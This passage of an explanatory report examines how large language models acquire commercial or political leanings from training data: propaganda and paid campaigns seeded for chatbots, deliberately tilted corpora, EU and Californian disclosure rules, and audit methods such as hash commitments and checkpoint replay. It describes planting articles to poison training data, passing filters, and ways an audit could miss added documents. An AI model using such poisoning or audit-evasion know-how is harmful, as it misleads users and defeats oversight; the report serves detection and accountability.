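This is much stronger evidence of purpose than anyone has published about the Pravda network, but it doesn't establish that the firm was aiming at training data. "GPT conversations" could refer to answers that a chatbot bases on pages it has just fetched, and the same contract pays for monthly search engine optimisation, which would help get pages fetched. Only part of the sum is for chatbots. The contract also calls for at least 50 million views a month from paid media, and Axios reported that at least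 80 per cent of the content was to suit young people on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube.

The evidence of an effect is thin and contradictory. Reporters at the Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites. Parscale's team told Axios that they were "seeing success" but gave no data. The news site Drop Site analysed chatbot answers and training data, and the Quincy Institute reports that disinformation experts who reviewed the analysis believe the campaign is working. An answer that resembles the sites' articles would not prove that the sites had influenced the chatbot, because many other people and organisations make the same arguments for Israel. A test would have to use claims or wording that appeared first on these sites.

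If a developer kept one web document in eighty, as the Olmo 3 team did, about six out of 500 paid articles would remain for training. Those six might also lose the notice at the bottom of the page that discloses who paid for them, because software that strips out footers would remove the notice and keep the article.

### Whether the developer intended the tilt

A developer can also tilt a model deliberately by choosing which training data to include, without anyone planting anything. The finished corpus seldom shows whether that happened. If it contains ten times as much praise for Brindlow as for other printers, the developer may have selected the praise or may have kept whatever the crawl collected. An investigator needs records of how the developer built the corpus to tell these apart, and can then measure the balance after each step. The figures below are invented.

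| Stage | Pages favouring Brindlow | Pages favouring its rivals | Rival pages per Brindlow page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original crawl | 40,000 | 400,000 | 10 |
| After filters for spam, length and language | 4,000 | 40,000 | 10 |
| After a quality classifier | 2,000 | 16,000 | 8 |
| After a hand-made list of blocked sites | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1 |

Almost all of the tilt appears when the developer applies the list of blocked sites, so the investigator should ask who chose those sites and why. The reason may be innocent. The publishers of the rival reviews may have asked the developer to leave their pages out, for example. The case for intent is strong if the list omits similar sites that favour Brindlow, if Brindlow paid the developer, or if staff measured how often the model recommended Brindlow before and after the change and kept the version that recommended it more often.

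If the imbalance was already in the crawl, the developer probably just collected data carelessly, since the rivals' reviews might have been in magazines that block crawlers. The small change at the quality classifier is harder to judge, because a classifier can favour one side even if nobody designed it to. If the developer noticed this and left it alone, the tilt was no longer accidental, even though nobody had planned it.

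Repetition of sources in the training data needs the same check as their removal. If a developer trains a model seven times on articles from a government's news agency and once on articles from comparable newspapers, the agency gets more weight even though nothing was deleted. A count of distinct documents would not reveal this.

*TildeOpen LLM* documents what its developers deliberately removed from the training data and why, so readers can assess the decision even if they disagree with it. The developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under European Union sanctions from every language, and describe this as a legal obligation. They also chose to filter certain topics out of the Russian-language text only. They say they did this because Russian law punishes dissenting views, with up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine. They acknowledge that the filter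 may also have removed genuine discussion from forums.

Post-training can give a model a preference that its developer did not choose. GPT-4o rated the answers used to train Tulu 3, another open model from the Allen Institute. Parikh found that this stage moved Tulu's choices about 8 percentage points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends, with a range of error from 2 to 14. The comparison is approximate because Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. The Allen Institute had no evident reason to promote those brands.

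The most obvious motive for planting advertising is a company's self-interest, and the evidence for it is mixed. When Parikh asked for an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92 per cent of their answers, while other companies' models did so in 15 per cent. That could be a commercial decision or a side effect of teaching a model its name. However, Google's models recommended Google's search engine and its Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did, which would be unlikely if Google had set out to advertise through its chatbot.

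## What developers disclose about their data, and how disclosures can be checked

Investigators need a developer's records to find out whether the developer deliberately slanted its model or trained it on a certain website. Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but a developer can comply with both laws without revealing whether its model trained on a particular page.

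### What each level of access can prove

An investigator may suspect that a model learned to favour Brindlow from the shop's page "Why we recommend Brindlow printers". What they can prove depends on what the developer has released.

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can establish about the page | Models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A summary in general terms | At most, that the page is too new to be in the training data | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.5 |
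| The names of the public datasets used | Whether the page was in a collection that the developer drew on | SmolLM3 |
| A list of crawled domains | Whether the developer collected text from the shop's site | None found by August 2026 |
| A searchable index of the final corpus | Whether the page's wording was in the training data, on any site | Olmo |
| The full corpus, training code and checkpoints | Whether training on the page changed the model's answers | Olmo, Apertus |

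The Allen Institute publishes checkpoints of Olmo, which are copies of the model saved during training. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, publishes checkpoints and training code for its Apertus models, along with scripts for rebuilding their corpus. NVIDIA has released large parts of the data behind its Nemotron models. Meta has released the weights of Llama 3.1, so anybody can download the model and run completion tests on it, but nobody outside Meta can search its corpus.

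Much of what researchers know about tracing leanings depends on the Olmo models. The experiments by Graf, Nadkarni, Banaei and their colleagues would all have been impossible with a model whose data is secret. The drawback is that one institute's choices affect all of this research. If its filters remove advertising unusually well, researchers will underestimate how much advertising reaches other models.

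A closed developer could offer a searchable index of its training corpus without releasing the corpus itself. It would have to limit the number of searches, because someone who can count how often each possible word follows a phrase can reconstruct the text one word at a time.

### The European template

Since 2 August 2025, any developer that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training data, even if the model is free and open. Developers of older models have until August 2027. The form they must fill in is part of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, but not documents that a chatbot retrieves while answering. The amount of detail depends on the source:

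- **Public datasets:** the name of each dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type (such as text or images), and a general description of the rest.
- **Pages the developer crawled itself:** the crawler's name, the dates, the types of site, and a list of the top 10 per cent of domains by the amount of content collected. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
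- **Licensed data:** whether there is any, and of what type.
- **Other private datasets:** their names if these are already public, and otherwise a general description.
- **Users' data:** whether the developer trained on it, and which services it came from.
- **Text written by AI models:** the names of the models, if they are on the market.

The developer doesn't have to reveal how much of the corpus came from each source. It reports the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle box covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A developer that used only part of a public dataset must describe its general approach to choosing that part, but it can leave out a hand-made list of blocked sites, even if the list caused most of a tilt towards Brindlow. If an office-supply retailer's chatbot wrote the training examples, the developer would name the underlying model in the summary's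 entry for AI-written text, but could omit the system prompt instructing the chatbot to favour Brindlow.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, 2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has since postponed other parts of its AI Act, but Massa, Grech and Scicluna advise that the duties on general-purpose models still apply.

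The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had contacted developers who had not published the form or had ignored informal questions about copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

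However, enforcement won't show whether a model was trained on a given site. The European Commission says in its notice that the AI Office will supervise the summaries without checking whether a developer used specific content. A complete and well-written form should therefore satisfy the office, regardless of what the corpus contains.

### American rules

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), the law requires a "high-level summary" on twelve subjects, including how the developer acquired and cleaned the data, and whether the data includes copyrighted, personal or AI-generated material. The law does not provide a form to fill in or require a list of domains.

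xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continues. Loring (2026), in *When Courts Become the Regulator*, notes that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, which leaves open whether the law is constitutional. xAI then appealed to the Ninth Circuit. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* gives a timetable in which both sides filed their arguments by mid-July, and the appeal was still under way when Orr wrote in late October.

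The US government also sets conditions on the language models it buys. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put these requirements into contracts. Vendors can show that they comply by disclosing material such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations, and the order discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data. An agency can therefore find a partisan instruction in a system prompt, but it will usually learn little about a slant that the model picked up from web pages. The word "intentionally" suggests that such a slant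 would not break the rule.

### What the main developers have published

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that in January 2026, six months after the European duty to publish these summaries began, none could be found from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It did find four from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The Phi-4 document had a sentence about obeying the law on personal information where it should have stated whether Microsoft had trained on public data.

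The approach of enforcement clearly led developers to publish more summaries. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the same research group at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that the group thought should have a summary but did not, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The group grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can find it and act on it).

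| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

A high grade doesn't mean that outsiders can trace a model's leaning to its training data. Bria 3.2, an image model, got a B+ and an A, but its developer reports training it only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about such data. Someone looking for advertising in the licensed data would learn almost nothing from the summary.

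The low grades reflect specific omissions. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no developer had named the sites it crawls, although the form requires a list. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl but did not say which releases. The Californian statements are vaguer still. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions rather than details about individual datasets.

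### Testing a summary on a propaganda site

As Orr describes it, OpenAI's Californian statement lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. The Pravda network's English-language site is publicly available, so the statement is compatible with an OpenAI model having trained on every page of it or on none. The same is true of the BBC's site and the site of the shop that sells Brindlow printers.

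A summary that named the Common Crawl releases a developer used would make it much easier to judge whether a site's pages were in the training data. DFRLab found 37 pages from the English Pravda site in the November 2024 crawl and about 40,000 a year later. If an investigator knew that a developer had used only the earlier crawl, they could more or less rule out the site as a source from Common Crawl. If the developer had used the later one, filters might still have removed most of the pages. At Olmo 3's rate of keeping one web document in eighty, about 500 of the 40,000 would remain, though the true number might be very different because the site's pages are so alike.

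Dates can give a firmer answer, because a model can't have trained on a page written after its data was collected. The European form has a field for the latest month of data collection. AI Accountability Lab found that Anthropic's summaries used wording like "some data was collected up to" a date. Other data could be newer, so that date can't rule out a page written after it.

For Olmo 3, the investigator could search the corpus for the site's address and then for sentences from its articles, which would also find copies of the articles on other sites. The searches would take minutes.

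### Why a list of domains would not be enough

Even if every developer supplied the list of domains that the European form requires, the lists would leave out Common Crawl and other ready-made collections, because the requirement covers only what a developer's own crawler collected. A developer that trains entirely on public datasets has no domains to list, even if those datasets contain millions of propaganda pages.

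The threshold excludes most small sites. If a developer's crawler covered as many domains as Common Crawl did in August 2026, the list would have about 3.3 million names and leave out nearly 30 million. The average domain in that crawl had 65 pages, so Reliable Russian News, with nearly 10,000, would almost certainly be on the list. A site with a dozen articles praising Brindlow would probably be left out. If someone placed 250 articles on 250 small sites, the list might omit all of those sites. A start-up that listed only its 1,000 largest sources might leave out Reliable Russian News as well.

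Being on the list is also weak evidence that a model was trained on much of a site's content. Developers rank domains by how much they collected from each, so a site could appear near the top even if the filters later removed nearly all its pages.

Text is also copied between sites. Most of the Chinese state wording in CulturaX came from outside known government and news domains, so even a complete list of sources would not have revealed it.

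The European Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they collected protected works from a given domain. This would help with sites below the threshold, but disclosure is voluntary, and a researcher asking about somebody else's propaganda site may not qualify.

### Committing to the data before training

Readers of a published summary have to take the developer's word for it. To make the summary checkable, the developer can commit to the contents of the corpus before training starts, without revealing them, by using a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

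1. The developer calculates the fingerprint of every document.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and calculates a new fingerprint for each pair.
3. It repeats this until only one fingerprint is left, and publishes that before training.

With 9.7 billion documents, as in Olmo 3's cleaned web collection, this takes 34 rounds of pairing. The developer can later prove that the Brindlow page was in the corpus by showing the page and the 34 fingerprints it was combined with, one per round, which total about a kilobyte. Anyone can repeat the 34 calculations and check that they produce the published fingerprint. The developer can't add or remove a page afterwards without changing that fingerprint.

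The method needs little computation. If the average document is 5,000 bytes long and one processor core can handle a gigabyte a second, the first round takes about half a day, and the rest takes less. However, the method finds only exact copies. A developer could prove that the shop's page wasn't in the corpus even if the corpus contained a copy with one comma changed. The developer could also commit to one corpus and train on another.

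### Repeating random parts of the training

The developer can save checkpoints at regular intervals and record which documents it used between them, so that an auditor can check whether it trained on the corpus it committed to. The auditor picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each one, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

If the developer divides the run into 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeats ten, the audit uses about 1 per cent of the original training's computing, or about $1 million for a run that cost $100 million. The developer must also store the checkpoints. With AdamW, a checkpoint holds each weight and two running averages for it, which take about 12 bytes per weight, so 1,000 checkpoints of a model with 100 billion weights would take up 1.2 petabytes.

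Suppose the developer secretly added 250 documents in praise of Brindlow. If they are all in one stretch, ten random checks have only a 1 per cent chance of including it. If they are scattered at random, about 221 of the 1,000 stretches contain at least one, and ten checks have a 92 per cent chance of including such a stretch. But the auditor might still miss the added documents, because each affected stretch would usually contain only one or two. Repeating a stretch of training doesn't give exactly the same result even when the developer is honest, and the effect of a single document could easily be too small to distinguish from that noise. Software that does every calculation in a fixed order would remove the noise, but it makes training slower.

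Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud suggested a check in 2023 that takes less computation. A model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should be unusually good at predicting the documents that the developer claims to have used immediately before it. This can expose a record padded with respectable documents that the model never trained on, but it can't reveal a few hundred documents missing from the record, because the auditor doesn't know to test them.

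The auditor also has to confirm that the first checkpoint contains only random numbers and that the last one matches the model customers use. Otherwise the developer could have trained on other text before or after the recorded run.

### Auditors with private access

Most of these checks require access to the data, which a developer may prefer to give to a few trusted auditors rather than to the public. The auditors could search the corpus on the developer's own machines and publish only their findings, such as the number of documents that came from the Pravda network. They could also compare the corpus at several stages of curation to find where a slant was introduced.

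An audit mainly requires building the index, which would take a large company's computers hours or days, and time from people who know what to look for. Keeping the auditor independent is harder. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models can publish, according to a Reuters investigation described in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). If a developer can veto the findings, readers can't tell whether an auditor who published nothing about propaganda found none. The contract should therefore require the auditor to publish the answer to each agreed question, whatever it is.

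An auditor also sees only what the developer provides. If the developer published a fingerprint of its corpus beforehand, the auditor can check that the corpus provided matches it. Outsiders can test the developer's claims by looking for passages that the model has memorised or for random marker strings that publishers have planted. If a developer denied training on RT but its model completed an RT article almost word for word, the developer would need to explain the match. Staff who know of an undeclared dataset can now report it to the AI Office through a confidential channel, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

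Searching a corpus cannot reveal why the developer built it that way. Orr argues that disclosure laws neglect these reasons, and gives web crawlers as an example. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, but nobody outside the companies knows how they decide which pages to collect first. Earlier research suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. An auditor would need internal messages and dated lists of blocked sites, as well as the corpus, to learn the reasons. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from, but they doubt that market incentives alone will produce them.

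### Why developers keep the data secret

Copyright is probably developers' strongest motive for secrecy. Orr points out that lawsuits give them a reason to reveal as little as possible, since a list of sources can become evidence. But copyright holders can't enforce their rights without knowing who used their work, and helping them do so is one of the main purposes of the European summary. Secrecy is also less useful once a case reaches court, where a judge can order a company to hand over its documents.

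Developers also cite competition as a reason for secrecy. In its suit over California's training data disclosure law, xAI called training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that forced disclosure violates the US Constitution by taking its property and compelling it to speak. California's attorney general answered that the law requires developers to disclose only facts that help consumers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supported the state, arguing in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that a few large companies control what the public can learn about systems that shape what people read.

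xAI's argument has some force against publishing a full corpus, which a rival could simply copy. It is much weaker against the summaries that developers have actually published, from which a rival could learn very little. The Allen Institute and the Swiss AI Initiative show that full disclosure is possible, but neither depends on selling its models, so they don't show that a commercial developer could afford it.

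Privacy is a good reason not to publish users' conversations, and crawled pages contain personal details too. A developer can still name the websites it crawled or the Common Crawl releases it used.

Disclosure can also help attackers. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence officers who break into an AI company, work out how its filters operate and then flood public sites with text that will pass them. If the company had published its filters, the officers would not have needed to break in. Olmo 3's filters are public, so an advertiser could test a draft on them before posting it. A developer worried about this could keep its filters private and still name its sources.
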